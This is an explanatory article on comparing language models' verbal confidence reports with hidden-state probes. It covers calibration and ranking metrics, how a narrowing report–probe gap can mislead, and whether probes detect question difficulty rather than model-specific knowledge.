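# When a narrowing gap between model reports and internal probes is not progress

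## What is compared when a model's report is set against a probe?

A language model can output an answer to a question along with an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers call this estimate verbal confidence, and it is one kind of self-report, meaning a model's output about its own state. Researchers with access to the numbers the network computes while it works can get a second estimate by training a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. The two estimates often differ, and the difference is called the gap. Researchers often treat a large gap as a sign of poor self-report and a shrinking gap as progress.

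*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a disagreement. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, was asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model wrote that it thought the city was York but was "not 100% sure", then gave York as its final answer with a confidence score of 85%. The probe's score for the same answer was 0.665, or about 67%. Both scores are high for a wrong answer, though the probe's is less so.

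Xi and colleagues picked this example for the size of that difference, so the size is not typical. Among 14,951 traces (a trace is one run of reasoning plus answer), they found 493 where the two estimates lay 18 to 22 points apart, and they list five. In the other four, the model was right and the probe's score was again the lower one, so the report was closer to the outcome. Because an answer is either right or wrong, no single answer can settle whether 85% or 67% was the better estimate. Settling that takes many answers and a way to score the estimates against them.

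### The report

Getting a verbal confidence takes only a prompt. Xi and colleagues tell the model to think about how confident it is on a scale from 1 to 100 and to write its answer and score on a final line. A script then extracts the score and divides it by 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that lists ten verbal classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and tells the model to choose one without explanation. The timing also varies. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asks for confidence once before the model answers and once after.

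The format in which a model reports its confidence affects the comparison. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five worded labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with points lost for a wrong answer. If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the answers in much the same order. The rank correlations between formats, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Part of the reason is that the numerical replies hardly varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher.

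Sometimes a model gives no usable report. On one of Xi and colleagues' question sets, Qwen3-14B produced a readable score in only 72% of traces, while the probe could score all of them.

### The probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer of the network reads this list and adds an update to it, and how the list that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. The running list is called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is a hidden state, and all such internal numbers are called activations. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers. These numbers have no labels, so one has to test whether they carry information about the answer being right.

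A linear probe is the simplest test. It multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function, which maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model.

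To train the York probe, Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. A second model marked each answer right or wrong. They saved the hidden state at the last token before the answer began, and fitted the weights so that p was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They used separate validation questions to choose which layer to read (the 24th). They then scored the probe on 1,000 fresh TriviaQA questions with ten traces each, and on 1,000 questions from each of three other sets. Fresh questions are essential because a probe with 5,120 weights and 10,000 training examples can partly memorise its training set, so a high score there would mean little. Ghosh and colleagues also require a probe to beat copies trained on shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the words of the question.

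What a probe measures depends on the labels it is trained on. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Both worked on unseen questions, the confidence probe better than the correctness probe, and their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). The stated confidence therefore has its own internal trace. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that in Gemma 3 27B this trace appears at the line break just after the answer, before it appears at the point where the model writes its confidence. Researchers who describe a gap between report and probe normally mean a probe trained on correctness.

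The idea of comparing a model's report with a probe is older than these experiments. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) considered having a model predict whether it could answer a question either through an extra output attached to the network or by stating a percentage in words. They pursued the extra output but retrained the whole model along with it, so it was a forerunner of today's probes but not quite the same.

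Even if the probe is often the better guide, most people cannot use it, because it needs the model's activations and commercial text services do not return them. Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through what they stated, and could use probes only on the five open models. By contrast, anyone who reads a model's output can see the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar give the example of a physician who hears "95% confident" about a diagnosis that the model gets right 40% of the time. Researchers therefore want models to report what the probe detects, and some, including Xi and colleagues, train models to state the probe's number.

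### Ranking well and being calibrated

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. Discrimination, usually measured by AUROC, is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration, usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), is how closely its probabilities match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. The Brier score, also common, measures a mixture of both.

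| Answer | Outcome | Spread out | Bunched high | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2 | right | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 4 | right | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **ECE**, two bins (lower is better) | | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
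| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. There are nine such pairs here. In the "spread out" column, the right answer has the higher confidence in eight of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. The exception is answer 4 against answer 3. A tie counts as half, so a constant signal scores 0.5, the value for chance. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe AUROC as the share of bets one would win by always backing the more confident answer of such a pair. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every number in a column doesn't change it.

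For ECE, sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the distance between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average those distances, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The answers in the "spread out" column can be split into two bins, one for confidences above 0.5 and one for the rest. The upper bin has an average confidence of 0.70 and two right answers out of three, a difference of 0.03. The difference in the lower bin is also 0.03, so the ECE is 0.03. With ten bins, each answer is in its own bin, and the ECE of the same numbers rises to 0.37. ECE needs many answers, and its value depends on how the researcher chooses the bins.

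The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. For "spread out" that is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 6, or about 0.16.

The "bunched high" signal ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated because it averages 95% when only half the answers are correct. Someone could use it to decide which answers to double-check, but taking the number at face value would lead them to greatly overestimate how likely the answers are to be correct. "Always 0.5" has no calibration error, since half the answers are correct, but it gives every answer the same score and so can't be used to pick out the wrong ones.

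Both failures occur in practice. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, one signal was among the best at ranking for 11 of 12 models but among the worst calibrated for several of them. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Of the three signals they compared, verbal confidence had the lowest calibration error, because its values were close to 28%, but it was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that calibration was close to uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, most clearly where they inferred confidence from hedging words such as "probably".

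### Four things that go by the name of gap

The most direct measure of the gap is the probe's value minus the report's on a single item. For York it is 0.665 − 0.85, or −0.185. Averaging these differences over many items can hide disagreement, since +0.2 on one question and −0.2 on the next cancel to zero. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this. That average can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so a small value shows only that the report and probe agree, and they may agree on something false.

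The gap can also be a difference in AUROC or in ECE. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.913 and the verbal confidence of Qwen3-14B had one of 0.812, a gap of 0.10. On the same traces, the probe's ECE was 0.014 and the report's was 0.529, a gap of −0.52, which favours the probe because lower ECE is better. The gap between the same two signals on the same answers is therefore moderate in AUROC and very large in ECE. In Kale's results on mathematics questions, before the model had answered, the best probe improved on the report by 0.05 in AUROC but by only 0.01 in ECE, so a study that reported ECE alone would have found almost no gap.

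An ECE gap also depends on the choice of bins, because ECE itself does. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, the report's ECE was lower than the probe's by 0.013 with 15 bins but by only 0.001 with 10, although the models, probes and answers were the same.

Finally, some researchers report a weak correlation between the two signals. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.086 between raw verbal confidence and the internal and behavioural signals they measured. On this measure, a low number means a wide gap. Correlation ignores scale, so a report can correlate perfectly with the probe even if it is 20 points higher on every question.

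### Random error and reliability

All of these gaps come from measurements, which vary from one reading to the next. A model asked the same question in several separate runs may state 85%, then 80%, then 90%. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, splits each reading into a true score, which is the average one would get over endless repetitions, and random error, which is the difference between the reading and that average. A true score doesn't have to be correct. If a model's stated confidence in York averages 85%, its true score is 85%, even if York is the wrong answer.

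Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from differences in true scores. If a model's stated confidences have a variance of 0.04 across questions, and 0.01 of that is run-to-run noise, reliability is 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the same prompt (test-retest reliability) or by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning (parallel-forms reliability). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends both, and warns that the retest is still necessary when a model's sampling randomness is set to zero.

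The two checks can give very different results. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), language models rated the states of users. Several ratings had a test-retest reliability of 0.93 to 0.99 from a single run, and above 0.999 when averaged over four runs, because averaging cancels random error. By contrast, the correlations between Ghosh and colleagues' three formats were near zero. This suggests that a model's confidence can be steady under repetition and still depend heavily on how one asks, although the formats are not a clean test of rewording, since choosing to pass is a different task from naming a number.

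Probe scores also have random error. The hidden state before the answer varies between sampled traces, and a probe fitted to other examples would have somewhat different weights. Random error in either the reports or the probe scores pulls the correlation between them towards zero, so a weak correlation may reflect poor measurement as much as real disagreement. The difference between a report and a probe score also includes the random error of both.

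## In what ways can the gap narrow?

The gap is one number made from two, so it can fall because either of them has moved. Write P for the probe's score and R for the report's score on the same measure, with 0 marking the first measurement and 1 the second. Then:

gap₁ − gap₀ = (P₁ − P₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

The change in the gap is the change in the probe's score minus the change in the report's score. Someone who knows only that the gap fell can't work out either change.

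Suppose a probe starts with an AUROC of 0.80 and the model's verbal confidence with one of 0.55, a gap of 0.25. After some training the gap is 0.08. These are four of the ways to get there:

| | Probe | Report | Change in probe | Change in report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.55 | | | 0.25 |
| Better report | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | +0.17 | 0.08 |
| Weaker probe reading | 0.63 | 0.55 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
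| Both causes | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.10 | +0.07 | 0.08 |
| Both worse | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The first outcome is what people usually mean by progress. In the second, the stated confidence is no more useful than before, whether the probe's score fell because signal was lost or only because the representation drifted. In the third, the report's improvement accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.17 drop in the gap. In the last, the report is slightly worse than at the start. The report can also improve without narrowing the gap. If the probe had ended at 0.90 and the report at 0.65, the report would have gained 0.10 and the gap would still be 0.25.

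The same accounting works for any two measurements, including two sets of questions. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, which gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. They trained a probe on its activations and compared the ECE of the two signals on the main test questions and on two less familiar sets:

| Questions | Probe ECE | Report ECE | Size of gap |
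|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| Sports news | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Al Jazeera news | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.038 |

The gap on sports questions is about half the gap on the main set. The probe's worse calibration on sports questions accounts for 0.020 of the 0.024 difference, and the report's better calibration accounts for only 0.004. On the Al Jazeera questions both signals are much worse calibrated than on the main set, and the gap is still smaller.

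### No gap and no information

The gap can even be zero when neither signal helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both its report and the probe give 30% for every question. The difference on each item is zero. Both signals have an ECE of zero because 30% matches the overall accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.5 because they are constant, so the gaps in ECE and AUROC are also zero.

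Because a probe that performs near chance easily gets a low ECE, Sarfati and colleagues prefer the Brier score for comparing probes across layers. The Brier score can expose the problem because it splits, approximately when the confidences are binned, into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy, and the calibration error is a squared version of the one in ECE. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level differs from a. The constant 30% signal has a resolution of zero, which leaves a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ghosh and colleagues compared report and probe on 842 questions. The two had almost the same ECE with ten bins, but the probe's resolution was much higher, at 0.052 compared with 0.032 for the report, even though they had trained the probe to predict whether the model's repeated answers would agree,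 not whether they were right.

Recalibration can make two signals agree more closely without changing the model's answers. When Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated stated confidences and probe scores, each separately for every combination of model and question set, the correlation between the two rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between these groups. Recalibrating a weak signal pulls it towards the average accuracy of its group, so both signals end up high for easy groups and low for hard ones.

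Training can also narrow the measured gap without making a model's reports better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the model learning only from the confidence values it outputs. Before training, fewer than 5% of its responses gave a value below 50%. They prove that training's effect on each value is limited by how often the model produces it, so rare values hardly change. The model mostly shifted its answers among a few high values until its average confidence was closer to its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was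 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. If the gap were measured by ECE against a steady, better calibrated probe, it would appear to be narrowing.

### What share of the gap has closed?

Researchers often express progress as a share of the gap closed. There are at least three ways to calculate it. One can take the fall in the gap as a share of the old gap, or divide the report's gain by the distance it had to cover, and that distance can end at the old probe score or the new one:

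- fall in the gap: (gap₀ − gap₁) / gap₀
- gain against the old probe score: (R₁ − R₀) / (P₀ − R₀)
- gain against the new probe score: (R₁ − R₀) / (P₁ − R₀)

For the four outcomes above, these give:

| | Fall in the gap | Against old probe | Against new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better report | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Weaker probe reading | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Both causes | 68% | 28% | 47% |
| Both worse | 68% | −12% | −60% |

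The first column doesn't distinguish between the outcomes. The old probe score is a fixed target, while the new one may have moved towards the report, so a gain of 0.07 covers 28% of the distance to the old score but 47% of the distance to the new one. The fixed target is safer for judging whether the report improved. In Xi and colleagues' results, training cut the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.024. The original model's probe had an ECE of 0.015, so the report covered 94% of the distance to the fixed target.

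Alignment researchers already use a ratio of this kind when they train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the strong model's gain over the weak one when trained on the weak model's labels, divided by its gain when trained on correct labels. The strong model's performance with correct labels is the ceiling, and it comes from a separate training run, so it stays the same when researchers try different methods. A probe refitted to the model under study does not provide a fixed ceiling.

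A small denominator makes any of these shares unstable. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this worry about a test of 500 mathematics problems, where each problem is worth 0.2 points. The weak model scored 11.4 and the ceiling model 19.6, so solving one more problem changes the share recovered by 2.4 percentage points. In the "both worse" row above, the distance to the new probe score is 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the report's final AUROC would change the share by 20 percentage points.

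The size of the loss also depends on the baseline it is measured from. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often ten sampled answers agree. The ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, the trained report reached 0.774, and the paper puts the loss at about 22.5%. The loss is 45% if measured from chance (0.5), and 51% if measured from the 0.554 that the model's verbal confidence scored before training.

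### The measure can decide whether there is a gap

The main forecasting test had 302 questions with ten answers each. Sarfati and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and the stated probability had 0.758, so there is no gap by that measure. There is a clear gap in ECE, which was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability.

Both results are right. The stated probabilities were close to accurate below 50% and too high above it. Answers given about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44% of the time. The 93% answers were still right more often than the 75% answers, so the order was good even though the probabilities were too high. A user could correct much of the error with a conversion table that replaces 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. That would narrow the ECE gap without making the model's report any better at picking out wrong forecasts.

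On two general-purpose models, however, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was ahead by about 0.10 and 0.09 in AUROC, as well as by a wide margin in ECE. The AUROC advantage on GLM-4.7-Flash is uncertain because the model's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, which the probe could read. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the advantage fell to 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111.

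They also tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics before and after training designed to improve its calibration. They compared the probe with the best other confidence signal, which was not always the model's stated confidence. In AUROC, the gap fell from 0.142 to 0.064 while both signals improved, the probe from 0.894 to 0.929 and the other from 0.752 to 0.865. In ECE, the probe's lead disappeared, partly because the probe got worse, going from 0.083 to 0.143. So the gap narrowed for different reasons on the two metrics, even though the training and the problems were the same. The ECE result is harder to interpret because the best other signal before training was not the same one as after.

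Measures of agreement can conflict too. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the option a model chose with the option a probe predicted to be correct. After they adjusted activations in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model and the probe each got 36.6% of a set of mathematics questions right, so the accuracy gap was zero, but they chose the same option on only 75.9% of the questions. On a set of logic problems, a one-layer adjustment raised agreement from 62.1% to 83.1%, but the probabilities that the model and the probe gave to the options moved further apart (KL divergence rose from 0.23 to 0.31).

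The choice of what the probes should detect matters as much as the formula for the gap. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on three small models detected injected errors with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best signal in the models' visible output reached 0.57 to 0.62. The same probes scored between 0.49 and 0.53, which is chance, at predicting whether an injected error would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that reported everything these probes detect would still not show which errors make its answer wrong.

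### Both scores need the same unit

Subtracting a report's score from a probe's score makes sense only if both are on the same scale. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign. The model replied in free text, and a script counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

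The 98.2% is the share of message pairs ranked correctly. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards flagged, which does not account for false alarms. A model that replied "call 911" to every message would be useless for triage, but its sensitivity would be 100% and the gap would be −1.8 points.

The paper holds enough numbers to redo the comparison in matching units:

| Unit | Probe | Model's replies | Gap in points |
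|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC minus sensitivity (as published) | 98.2% | 45.1% | 53 |
| AUROC for both | 98.2% | 64.8% | 33 |
| Accuracy for both | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26 |
| Sensitivity for both | 90–100% | 45.1% | 44–55 |

The second row uses a result derived in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) for signals that can only be yes or no. If ties count as half, the AUROC of such a signal is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of benign cases it does not flag). For Qwen that is (45.1% + 84.4%) / 2. Muschelli warns that this figure depends heavily on how one treats ties, and suggests comparing accuracy, or sensitivity and specificity, at a chosen cutoff.

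The range in the last row is based on the probe's accuracy. The probe made 15 mistakes in 400 messages, so even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of the 144. The published figure of 53 points therefore falls within the possible range for sensitivity only by coincidence.

The probe is well ahead in every unit, so the subtraction points to a real difference between the probe and the replies. But it doesn't mean that the model recognises and then ignores 53% of hazards, and you can't compare the figure with an AUROC gap from another study or track it over time. The figure also depends on the script, which originally missed advice phrased in the third person, such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined script, sensitivity rose to 72.9% and the gap, calculated the published way, fell to 25 points, although the model's replies were the same.

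Some of the probe's lead may have little to do with hazards. A physician wrote half of the messages, and the other half came from real patient encounters. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician-written half, while 188 of the 256 benign messages were in the real half. Labeling every physician-written message hazardous and every real one benign would be right 80% of the time (320 of 400), which is more accurate than the model's own replies. The probe could have learned to tell the two kinds of writing apart, and it already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer Basu and colleagues tested.

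## Is the probe a fair standard for judging the report?

It is fair to blame the report for a gap in the probe's favour, as researchers usually do, only if the probe reads something the model could have reported. If a model's activations register that its answer, York, conflicts with other facts it has stored, and the model still states 85% confidence, the report has left something out. But a probe could also score York low because questions about cultural history are hard for every model. A list of hard topics would then work as well as the activations, and the gap would not be evidence that the model had failed to report on its own state.

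The probe also has an advantage from its training. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of marked answers, while Qwen3-14B was given no marks before stating its confidence. Part of a gap like theirs may come from the marks rather than from the probe's access to internal states.

### Evidence that models hold more than they express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out what it would take to show that a model has knowledge it does not express. Their measure, K, applies to one question at a time. Score every candidate answer, pair each right answer with each wrong one, and count:

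K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

By one definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities. One example is Gemma 2 9B when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder because BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

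| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

P(True) is the probability that a model replies "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gives each of the two right answers less than a 50% chance of being correct. Like AUROC, K measures only ranking.

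Unlike the usual AUROC, K compares only answers to the same question. This addresses the worry about hard topics. A probe that detected only a question's difficulty would give all six answers the same score, and its K would be 0 because ties get no credit. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that it could not succeed by learning which questions the model gets right.

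"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. It then measured K, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scored higher. The probe had a higher K than any output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

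The size of these gaps depends on which output-based scores the researchers tried. They used three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). P(True) was the best in every combination. Without it, Llama's gap would have been much larger, because the other two scores trailed the probe by much more. The definition requires a comparison with every possible output-based score, which nobody can carry out, so the gap can narrow just because someone thinks of a better score.

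Gekhman and colleagues tried stated confidence in early experiments but dropped it because it performed poorly, so it is not among their three measures. A gap measured from stated confidence would therefore probably be wider than theirs. It also would not separate information that reaches the output probabilities but not the words from information that reaches neither.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares a probe with both a model's answers and the output scores behind them. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was given 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. It answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the margin between the model's output scores for YES and NO also separated them, with an AUROC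 of 0.887. The margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions but was never low enough to produce a NO. Moving the cutoff by an amount fitted on other problems raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

The probe was a fair standard in this case because the model could give better answers after seeing a few examples. But most of the fault was a misplaced cutoff, which could be found without the activations. Villuri and colleagues argue that the same is true of most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. Their result does not explain away Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and moving a cutoff doesn't change that order.

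Researchers can also test directly whether a model can report a particular internal reading. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) picked a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences by where the model's activations for each one fell along it. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples but stayed well below the best score theoretically possible. It did best on a direction that tracked whether the sentence described moral behaviour, and worse on directions that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. This suggests that a model can report some of what a probe could read, but far from all of it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that even this is too generous, because earlier studies of this type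 did not require access to internal states. A model could label the new sentence correctly by noticing, for instance, that the sentences with one label all describe cruelty.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Most studies of confidence, unlike Gekhman and colleagues', compare answers to different questions, so a signal can score well by tracking only how difficult each question is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A signal that gives 0.9 to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. It contains no information about the particular answer the model gave, and it would work equally well for any other model with the same accuracy on each group.

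A model's activations contain information about how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a probe's predictions and human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.58 on a set where the difficulty scores came from other language models' attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes human difficulty from a model's expected success rate, which is how often that model would answer a question correctly over many samples. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is meant to predict the success rate, but it can predict much of it from how difficult the question is for all models.

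*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with baselines for shared difficulty. It is modelled on the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person can't recall a word but would recognise it. The study gave six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and 21 attempts to name each word. Depending on the model, all 21 attempts failed for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

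In many of these failures, the model had learned something about the word it failed to produce. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked the right word from four options, and it gave the right word in 20 out of 20 samples when told that the first letter was u. Across the English failures that Xia and colleagues could classify, retrying without a hint recovered 11.2% of the words, and retrying with the first letter recovered 61.6%.

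They then tested how well various signals separate failed from successful naming, on four of the models in both languages:

| Signal | AUROC | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the other five models on the same word | 0.86–0.93 | five other models and an answer key |
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 | an answer and a second pass to score it |
| Spread of the sampled answers (entropy) | 0.73–0.81 | 20 samples |
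| Features of the word, such as frequency and length | 0.60–0.61 English, 0.73–0.75 Chinese | the target word |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.58–0.72 | one pass and access to activations |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 | one pass and access to output probabilities |
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 | a short reply |

The probe beat the stated rating, but the other five models' failure rate beat every probe, even though it contains no information from the model being tested. In Chinese, even the word features beat every probe, while in English three of the four probes beat the word features. On their own, the rows for the probe and the stated rating would make the study look like another case of a report that falls short of the model's internal state.

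The rating may also have scored low partly because the prompt asked how likely the model was to pick the word out of four options, not how likely it was to name it. But among words the model failed to name, the rating was no better at separating those it could recognise from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.48–0.56. The probe could not do this reliably either once Xia and colleagues chose its layer without using the test data. The test was weak, however, because they had only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words per model. There would be almost no gap between report and probe on this distinction, because neither is informative.

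Xia and colleagues conclude that most of what the probe detects is difficulty shared between models. The table alone does not prove this conclusion, because two signals can predict the same failures from different information. Testing it requires adding the activations to a difficulty baseline and measuring how much the prediction improves.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with baselines that don't use activations. The probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, a difference within the noise, and was 2.5 points less accurate for obscure items. The paper argues that little improvement should be expected because correctness depends on the world as well as the model, and the model need not represent it at all. By contrast, the model's own processing determines whether it refuses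 a question or makes up an answer, so its activations must contain that information.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a little more. Looped models run text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in a response, before the model had stated an answer, adding hidden states to a baseline of output probabilities and question features raised AUROC by about 0.05, and even that gain was uncertain. The paper does not conclude from this how much of the information in the hidden states is about difficulty. A second test held difficulty fixed by comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. On 73 such pairs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831), while the baseline was close to chance, so the probe did pick up something besides difficulty. In a larger breakdown, though, its success came almost entirely from pairs in which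 the wrong attempt settled on an answer first. The probe may be detecting early commitment, which is a useful warning sign but not quite the same as a mistake.

### Can another model's activations do the same job?

If a probe uses only public features of the question, one trained on a different model's activations should work equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The only exception was a slight advantage for Gemma's on factual questions.

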